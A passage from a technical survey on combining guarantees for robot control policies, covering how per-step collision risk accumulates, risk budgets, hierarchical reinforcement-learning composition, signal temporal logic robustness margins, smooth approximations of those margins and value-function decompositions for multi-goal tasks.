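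Such proofs cover runs of unlimited length, whereas tests need a time limit or a similar assumption.

### Why "never" decays

A chain of ten skills has ten opportunities to fail, but a robot that must never enter a hazard can fail at every step. If the chance of entering the hazard is ε per step, the probability that the robot is still safe after *t* steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ, which tends to zero as *t* grows. For a controller that makes ten decisions per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a collision, the probability of avoiding a collision is 96% over an hour, 42% over a day and 0.2% over a week.

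The robot would need a collision probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step to have a 0.95 probability of running for a year without a collision. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 58 years of collision-free operation.

The probability of never failing stays above zero if the risk declines quickly enough. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks in each period, so if the chance of a collision is 1% in the first minute and halves every minute after that, the total risk is at most 2%. The risk declines quickly enough, for example, when a robot crosses a busy area once and then parks.

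A supermartingale can prove such a bound. For safety alone, it is enough that the expected value of *V* does not rise. The robot then stays out of the hazard forever with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues note that this special case is the stochastic barrier function, the probabilistic counterpart of the barrier functions described earlier. No such function can exist for a robot with a constant collision risk at every step, because its probability of staying safe forever is 0.

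Switching between skills can bring the risk back. Suppose π_a parks the robot on one side of a forklift lane, π_b parks it on the other, and each crossing has a 1% chance of a collision. Each skill on its own keeps the robot safe forever with probability at least 0.99, since it crosses at most once. A controller that switches skills after every arrival makes the robot cross again each time. The probability that the robot is still safe is 37% after 100 crossings and less than 1% after 500. If the guarantees held with certainty, the controller could switch any number of times within a shared invariant set.

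There are two ways to repair this:

- **One shared function.** If the same *V* does not rise in expectation under either skill, it does not rise under any way of switching between them, and the bound 1 − 1/λ holds for the whole run. *V* plays the part of the shared invariant set. In the forklift example no useful *V* can exist, because endless crossing is certain to end in a collision.
- **A risk budget.** The controller adds up the risk it has already taken and treats the total as part of the state, like the number of entries to the cold room. With an allowance of 5%, it permits five crossings and then keeps the robot parked.

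Heck and colleagues caution that a filter that judges each action separately cannot keep the total probability of a violation below a threshold. This also follows from the budget, since a 1% risk that is acceptable on the first crossing may be unacceptable on the sixth, after earlier crossings have used part of the budget.

### Reusing skills in a larger building

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), also titled *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues train skills that cross one room and leave by a chosen door. A planner then selects the door to take in each room. It records where the robot entered, because the best exit may depend on the entrance.

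The paper proves that the value of a route is the product of the values of its rooms. Each room's value is an average over the states in which the robot may enter. This average is enough under the model's assumption that the entry states at each door follow a fixed distribution, regardless of how the robot behaved in the previous room. The values are also discounted by a factor γ per step, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one, and these discounts multiply along a route as probabilities do.

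The planner cannot use the neural networks directly, so training also produces a small model of each room. The researchers measure the model's error by the transition loss, which is the average distance between its predicted distribution over next states and the real one. The loss ranges from 0 to 1. They prove that the average difference between predicted and real values is at most γ/(1 − γ) times this loss, and use sampled runs to bound the loss with 95% confidence.

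With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the error bound is 99 times the loss. The four skills had estimated losses between 0.48 and 0.78, so their bounds range from about 48 to 77. Values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 1, which would require a loss of about 0.01 or less.

Combining the rooms also changes how the robot enters each one. During training, the researchers chose the distribution of starting states for each room, but in the full building the planner and the other skills determine it. Delgrange and colleagues show that in the worst case the loss in the building may be unrelated to the losses measured in training. They prove a bound for the building that holds if training covered the states that occur there. If exactly the same entry states are possible in training and in operation, the bound includes a factor equal to the largest ratio between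 an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, this factor is about 10⁴¹. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying what has to match, but it gives a useful number only if the probabilities match almost perfectly.

The experiments used a grid world where adversaries chase the robot. The researchers trained four skills, one for each direction, and reused them in every room and in larger buildings. The table gives averages over 30 runs per random seed. The last two columns show discounted values.

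| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The skills were clearly reusable up to 25 rooms, and a single policy trained on the nine-room building never learned to reach the target. But in the building with 49 rooms, the robot almost always failed, even with seven lives. The predicted value was nearly twice the measured value in the first row, more than twenty times as high in the next three, and several hundred times as high in the last, so the results do not support the paper's description of the two as close. One possible reason for the gap is that adversaries move between rooms, so the state in which the robot enters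 a room depends on what happened before, contrary to the model's assumption.

Delgrange returned to this weakness in 2026, writing that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution, even though the distribution shifts when the policy changes. He proposes updating the estimates while the robot operates, and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model that fits the data collected so far. He writes that methods with this kind of acceptance test exist for small problems but need a great deal of data and do not scale to general environments.

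## Combining robustness margins

Under a probability threshold, every successful run counts equally, however narrow the success. A robot that passes the spill at three metres and one that passes it at three centimetres both satisfy G ¬*h*, but their robustness margins differ. A robustness margin is a signed number, positive if a trace satisfies a formula and negative if it violates it, and its size indicates how far the trace is from changing that result.

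### The margin of a trace

Robustness margins are part of signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously. Manganaris and colleagues describe STL as extending LTL by replacing simple facts with comparisons, such as "the distance to the shelf is at most 0.5 m", and adding time windows to the temporal operators. For example, F₍₀,₁₀₎ *a* means that *a* becomes true at some moment in the next ten seconds.

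Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed the margin, which follows the structure of the formula:

- The margin of a comparison is the amount by which it holds, or minus the amount by which it fails.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller margin and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin in the time window and "eventually" the largest.
- For φ U ψ, each possible arrival time gets the smaller of ψ's margin at that time and φ's smallest margin up to then. The result is the largest of these numbers.

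Suppose a robot drives along a straight aisle at 2 m/s. The centre of a spill lies 3 m to the side of the aisle's 4 m mark, and the shelf stands at 8.2 m. Over four seconds, the robot must always stay at least 2 m from the centre of the spill and eventually come within 0.5 m of the shelf. The table gives its position once a second.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Distance to spill | Spill margin | Distance to shelf | Shelf margin |
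|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.2 | −7.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 6.2 | −5.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | −3.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The margin of the "always" requirement is the smallest number in its column, 1.0, and the margin of the "eventually" requirement is the largest in its column, 0.3. Their conjunction has a margin of 0.3, and their disjunction has a margin of 1.0. The formula "never within 0.5 m of the shelf" has a margin of −0.3.

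*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) restates the basic theorem that a positive margin implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation. A margin of zero implies neither. At exactly 0.5 m from the shelf, "at most 0.5 m" is true and its negation is false, but both have a margin of zero.

A disturbance smaller than the margin cannot change whether the formula holds. Suppose the disturbance changes the margin of every comparison by at most ε at every moment. Negation only flips the sign of a margin, so it doesn't affect the size of the change. "And", "or" and the temporal operators take the smallest or largest of a list of margins, which moves by at most ε if none of the margins in the list moves by more than that. By induction, the margin of the whole formula moves by at most ε, so it keeps its sign if it was further than ε from zero. *Temporal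 Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a general version for comparisons whose margins change at most in proportion to the disturbance.

Moving the robot by 0.2 m changes its distance to any point by at most 0.2 m, so every trace that stays within 0.2 m of the recorded one at each moment also satisfies both requirements. The tolerance may be larger than the margin. For example, "within 0.5 m of the shelf or not within 0.5 m of the shelf" is true wherever the robot is, but its margin is only 0.1 m when the robot is 0.4 m from the shelf.

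The bound compares positions at the same moment, so it offers little protection against delays. If the robot starts one second late, it is still 2.2 m from the shelf after four seconds, and the margin drops from 0.3 to −1.7. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses a separate measure for delays, called time robustness. For a single comparison in a formula, time robustness is how long the truth value stays the same before or after a given moment. Larger formulas again combine these times using minimum and maximum.

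### One policy and two policies

If one trace has margin *r*₁ for φ₁ and *r*₂ for φ₂, its margin for φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is the smaller of the two. The number of requirements doesn't by itself reduce the margin, so twenty requirements with margins of 0.3 have a joint margin of 0.3. By contrast, twenty requirements that are each guaranteed with probability 0.95 may have no joint guarantee, because their failure probabilities of 0.05 can add up to 1.

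The rule extends to a policy with many possible traces if each guarantee gives the worst-case margin. If every trace has a margin of at least *r*₁ for the first requirement and at least *r*₂ for the second, every trace has a joint margin of at least the smaller number. Average margins don't combine this way. In the next table, the margins for two requirements alternate between +3 and −1 across runs, and one is +3 whenever the other is −1.

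| Requirement | Odd runs | Even runs | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Either | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Both averages are positive, yet the conjunction fails in every run. An average over time can also be positive for a single run that contains a violation. If the robot in the aisle had come 1 m too close to the spill at second 2, its spill margins would still average 1.64. A margin based on averages, such as the one in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore needs additional rules to keep its sign correct.

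The margins that two different policies achieve do not show what one policy can achieve. On the two-door floor, the robot can leave the hall on either side but cannot return. The shelf and the dock lie on a line at −5 m and +5 m, with the hall between −1 m and +1 m, and the robot must come within 0.5 m of each place. π_a reaches the shelf exactly, with a margin of 0.5, and π_b does the same at the dock. The best joint margin is −3.5, which the robot achieves by going to the edge of the hall nearest the shelf, 4 m from it, and then driving to the dock.

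Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, give the example of a boat that can reach either of two downstream islands, but cannot cross the current from one to the other. They write *V*(*s*) for the best margin that any policy can achieve from state *s* in a deterministic environment. For two requirements,

*V*_{φ₁∧φ₂}(*s*) ≤ min{*V*_{φ₁}(*s*), *V*_{φ₂}(*s*)}.

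This holds because the best policy for the conjunction achieves at least the joint margin on each part, and no policy can exceed the best value for a part. The inequality can be strict even when the requirements are compatible. In a corridor 4 m wide, a robot can keep 4 m from the left wall or 4 m from the right wall, but the largest distance it can keep from both is 2 m, in the middle.

Without an opponent, the best margin for φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is exactly the larger of the best margins for φ₁ and φ₂. The best policy for the disjunction gets its margin from one of the two formulas, so the best margin for that formula alone is at least as large. With an opponent, the larger value is only a lower bound. If a colleague decides whether the robot goes to the shelf or the dock, the robot cannot guarantee a positive margin for either goal, but it can for the disjunction.

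### Metres and seconds

A program will compute the minimum of 0.3 metres and 20 seconds, but the result has no meaning. Suppose policy P passes the spill with 0.3 m to spare and arrives 20 s early, while Q has 0.5 m and 10 s to spare. With distance in metres, the minimum is 0.3 for P and 0.5 for Q, so Q looks better. With distance in centimetres, it is 20 for P and 10 for Q, so P looks better. Multiplying a margin by a positive constant never changes its sign, so both policies satisfy the task under either choice of units.

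An engineer can make position and time margins comparable by dividing each by the error expected in practice. With expected position errors of 0.1 m and delays of 5 s, P's margins become 3 and 4, and Q's become 5 and 2. P can therefore tolerate at least three times the expected error in either position or timing, while Q can tolerate only twice the expected delay.

The choice of scale also affects what a policy learns. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy trained on margins may reach its target and then move far away to increase its safety margin. Their theory allows any scale that leaves the sign unchanged, and their experiments mostly replaced margins with binary scores, so the results show how often a policy satisfies a task but provide little evidence about how large a margin it keeps.

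### Deadlines in a sequence

Suppose π_a always reaches the shelf within 60 seconds, and π_b always reaches the dock within 90 seconds of leaving the shelf. If every handoff state is a valid start for π_b, the sequence reaches the dock within 150 seconds. With an overall deadline of 170 seconds, the plan has 20 seconds to spare. If π_a instead takes 75 seconds, only 5 are left, even if π_b stays within its 90-second limit.

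Time margins add along a sequence. If π_a takes 10 seconds longer than its limit and π_b takes 15 seconds less, the robot reaches the dock 5 seconds before the 150-second limit. The smaller of the two margins is −10 seconds, which is the correct combined margin only if the robot must also meet each skill's own deadline. It may have to if, for example, a colleague collects a parcel from the shelf at a fixed time.

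The handoff condition must therefore include the elapsed time. In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) replace the first skill's target with one that changes over time. At each moment, the new target's margin is the smaller of the original target's margin and the best margin still achievable on the rest of the task. If π_b needs the full 90 seconds and the overall deadline is 150 seconds, the shelf is no longer a valid handoff after 60 seconds.

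A margin in the first skill's guarantee can also ensure that the second skill's guarantee applies at the handoff. Suppose the first skill guarantees arrival within 0.5 m of the shelf, but π_b's guarantee covers only starting positions within 0.2 m. If the first guarantee holds with a margin of at least 0.3 m, the first skill ends within 0.2 m of the shelf, where π_b's guarantee applies.

### Smooth approximations

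Many learning and planning methods adjust a policy using gradients, which measure how a small change to each input would affect the result. The exact margin usually depends on one requirement at one moment, so its gradient is zero for every other requirement and moment. Smooth approximations of minimum and maximum make the result depend on all the inputs, but some can make a violated requirement appear satisfied.

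For margins *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ and a positive number *k*, a common approximation of the minimum is

−(1/*k*) ln(e^(−*k r*₁) + … + e^(−*k r*ₘ)).

The sum is at least its largest term, which comes from the smallest margin, and at most *m* times that term. The result is therefore never above the true minimum and at most (ln *m*)/*k* below it. Because it never overstates the margin, it is safe for "and" and "always".

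The matching formula for the maximum, (1/*k*) ln(e^(*k r*₁) + … + e^(*k r*ₘ)), errs in the other direction. With *k* = 10 and two margins of −0.05, it gives about +0.02, although both requirements fail. Subtracting (ln *m*)/*k* makes it safe. A weighted average that gives larger margins more weight is also safe, because it can't exceed the largest margin. A weighted average is unsafe as a minimum, because it can exceed the smallest margin. Weighting margins of −0.01 and 0.2 by e^(−*k r*) with *k* = 10 gives about +0.01, although one requirement fails.

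| Approximation | For "and" and "always" | For "or" and "eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of a sum of exponentials | Safe | Unsafe unless corrected by (ln *m*)/*k* |
| Weighted average | Unsafe | Safe |

*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) builds its approximations from generalised means. Any mean of the margins lies between the smallest and the largest, so a mean alone cannot safely replace the minimum when some margins are negative.

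Safe approximations remain safe when nested, as long as "not" appears only directly before comparisons. Anywhere else, "not" would flip the sign and turn an underestimate into an overestimate. The approximation errors still accumulate with nesting. For an "always" requirement checked at 1,000 moments with *k* = 10, the approximation can fall 0.69 below the true margin, so a robot with half a metre to spare might appear to fail. Raising *k* to 70 reduces the possible error to about 0.1 but brings back the abrupt gradients that the approximation was supposed to smooth out.

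### Barrier functions and contracts with time limits

A control barrier function can enforce a deadline if it changes over time. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* cites a 2019 paper by Lindemann and Dimarogonas that introduced such functions for STL tasks. Suppose a robot is 8 m from the shelf and must come within 0.5 m of it in ten seconds. Let the allowed distance shrink steadily from 8.5 m at the start to 0.5 m after ten seconds, and let *B* be the allowed distance minus the actual distance. If a filter keeps *B* at zero or above, the robot arrives on time. At the edge of the allowed region, the robot must approach the shelf at 0.8 m/s or faster, so the filter may have no input to permit if the robot can't move that fast.

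Two such functions can conflict even when the task is possible. Suppose the dock is 2 m behind the robot's starting point, and so 10 m from the shelf, and the robot must also come within 0.5 m of the dock by second 20. If the allowed distance to the dock shrinks evenly from 10.5 m at the start to 0.5 m at second 20, it is 5.5 m at second 10, when the robot has to be at the shelf, at least 9.5 m from the dock. The engineer can resolve the conflict by keeping the dock limit at 10.5 m until second 10 and then shrinking it by 1 m/s.

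A smooth minimum based on exponentials is one way to combine several functions into one. If the combined function is at least zero, so is each part. *A Task Decomposition Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth approximation for conjunctions and splits each task into "always" and "eventually" parts. Time-varying barrier functions enforce the "always" parts, while the "eventually" parts enter the controller's objective as an attractive force towards the goal. This attraction alone does not guarantee that the system reaches the goal, because an objective is only a preference.

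Assume-guarantee contracts can use margins to limit how much two skills disturb each other. Suppose two arms must stay at least 0.5 m apart, and their planned paths leave 1 m between them. Each arm deviates from its path by at most 0.1 m plus half the other arm's previous deviation. If both deviations are at most 0.2 m, the next ones are at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 m. Both arms start on their paths, so they stay within 0.2 m of them, and the distance between the arms never falls below 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 m. The argument is circular because each arm's bound depends on the other's, but it is valid for the same reason as in the example of the vibrating arms.

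"Eventually" with a deadline is a safety property, so contracts of this kind can also cover STL goals with finite time windows, as long as each guarantee comes early enough for the other arm to use.

### Value functions for combined tasks

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the best achievable margin from every state. For reaching a goal *a* whose margin in state *s* is *r*_a(*s*), the value satisfies

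*V*_a(*s*) = max{*r*_a(*s*), max *V*_a(*s*′)},

where the inner maximum is over the states *s*′ that the robot can reach in one step. The robot either counts its current margin or moves to a state with a better prospect.

Since the minimum of two values is only an upper bound, Sharpless and colleagues derive an exact formula for two goals in either order. They first compute *V*_a and *V*_b, and then solve a third reaching problem with a new target margin:

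*r*(*s*) = max{min{*r*_a(*s*), *V*_b(*s*)}, min{*r*_b(*s*), *V*_a(*s*)}}.

A state is a good target if the robot is at one goal and can still reach the other. This is exact because every trace makes its closest approach to one of the goals first, and at that moment *V* for the other goal is at least the margin the trace later achieves for it. The new target's margin is therefore at least the trace's joint margin. Conversely, a robot that reaches a good target can then follow the best policy for the other goal.

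The table applies the formula to the floors with the shelf at −5 m and the dock at +5 m. On the one-door floor, the robot can move freely between the hall and the shelf.

| Where the robot switches goals | One-door floor | Two-door floor |
|---|---|---|
| At the shelf, then towards the dock | min{0.5, 0.5} = 0.5 | min{0.5, −5.5} = −5.5 |
| At the dock, then towards the shelf | min{0.5, −5.5} = −5.5 | min{0.5, −5.5} = −5.5 |
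| At the hall's edge nearest the shelf, then towards the dock | min{−3.5, 0.5} = −3.5 | min{−3.5, 0.5} = −3.5 |
| Best joint margin | 0.5 | −3.5 |

When the task is to reach a goal while always avoiding a hazard, the new target margin is the smaller of the goal's margin and the best safety margin achievable from then on. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated F-16 has to fly through a target region that has a wall directly behind it, so the aircraft must enter the region in a way that still allows it to turn.

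Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state to give the policy the memory it needs. For a task with two goals, the numbers are the best margin so far for each goal. For a task with a goal and a safety requirement, they are the best goal margin and the worst safety margin so far. Sharpless and colleagues prove that no further information about the past can improve the result.

Their learning algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, trains the separate values and the combined value together. It came first or second in every task when the researchers compared it with ten other algorithms on four simulated systems, with 1,000 runs per test. Most of the algorithms often achieved at least one of the two objectives, but few often achieved both. One of the other algorithms learned the two goals separately and pursued the one with the lower value first. When a simulated running robot had to reach a point ahead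 of it and a point behind it, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate was about twice that algorithm's in three of four noise settings. These results are for the best of three training runs, so typical performance may be lower.

The second paper, by Sharpless, So and colleagues, extends the decomposition to many goals, recurring goals and conditions that must persist. It treats a condition that must persist as a reaching problem, where the target margin at each state is the best margin with which the robot can maintain the condition from that state. If the robot can reach *N* goals in any order, the method needs up to 2ᴺ values, one for each possible set of remaining goals. If the order is fixed, it needs only one new value per goal.

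Tests of the paper's algorithm, VDPPO, reflected this difference. It reliably completed sequences of up to 128 targets when the order was fixed. When the goals could be completed in any order, its success rate fell as the number of targets grew, but it still outperformed the other methods. VDPPO also had the highest success rate in three more complex simulations of herding, deliveries and a robot arm. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it from 256 starting states. They also ran the herding and delivery policies on real drones and a four-legged robot, but these demonstrations don't provide a failure rate.

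*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses when a controller should switch from the combined value to the value of a remaining subtask. Its value functions take the history of states as input. The paper also uses these functions to filter an existing policy so that the policy completes a whole task, and demonstrates this on a small drone.

The exact formulas require deterministic moves. With random outcomes, averaging and taking a minimum don't commute, as in the example with margins of +3 and −1. The equalities then fail, as Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge in both papers. DOHJ-PPO still performed well with moderate noise in the running robot's motion. At the highest noise level, all methods did equally badly at reaching a goal while always avoiding obstacles.

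### Margins against an opponent

*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) studies pairs of objectives against an opponent, with drug dosing as an application. For sequences, an opponent can make the decomposition inexact. Suppose a robot must be at the shelf at some moment and, from then until it reaches the dock, stay out of a wash bay. The environment chooses between two routes:

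- shelf, wash bay, shelf, dock
- shelf, hall, hall, dock

Both routes satisfy the task, the one through the wash bay at the second visit to the shelf and the one through the hall at the first. But at the first visit, the robot cannot yet guarantee that it will avoid the wash bay, and there may be no second visit. The decomposition requires a moment when the robot is at the shelf and can already guarantee the rest. The environment can prevent any such moment by choosing the hall, so the decomposition wrongly reports that the task may fail.

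Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure, in which a disturbance pushes a point along a line. They prove that the decomposition is exact if postponing the handoff never makes the task easier. This condition holds when the robot must reach several targets in order before a common deadline, provided the constraints don't become stricter after it reaches a target. In the example, the constraints do become stricter, because the wash bay is forbidden only after the shelf visit that counts. The error is safe, since a robot that reaches the decomposed target can always complete the task.

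### Quantitative safety and liveness

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, extends the distinction between safety and liveness from true-or-false properties to quantitative ones, which assign each trace a value such as a margin or an average speed. Each finite prefix of a trace has a best value that some continuation could still achieve. This value never rises as the trace grows, so it approaches a limit.

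For values on a single numerical scale, the definitions amount to the following:

- A property is safe if this limit always equals the trace's actual value.
- A property is live if, on every trace that misses the highest possible value, the limit is greater than the actual value.

The smallest distance to the spill is a safe property, because the best value still possible is never more than the smallest distance so far. The closest approach to the shelf, with no deadline, is live. If a robot stays 4 m away, at every moment it could still drive to the shelf, so the best value still possible never falls to the actual value.

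Henzinger and colleagues prove that every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe property and a live one. The safe property assigns each trace the limit. The live property assigns the highest possible value to traces whose limit equals their actual value, and the actual value to all others. The minimum is always the actual value, because the limit is never below it. If the only values are "true" and "false", this is Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) applies the safe and live classification to automata that compute quantitative properties.

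The minimum and maximum of two safe properties are safe, so safety margins remain safe when combined with "and" or "or". The minimum of two live properties may not be live. For example, let one property be the long-run fraction of time a robot spends at the shelf, and the other the fraction it spends at the dock. Each is live, because after any finite run the robot could still spend the rest of its time at that place and reach 100%. Their minimum is not live, because a robot that divides its time equally gets 50%, which is below 100%, and no continuation of any prefix can do better.
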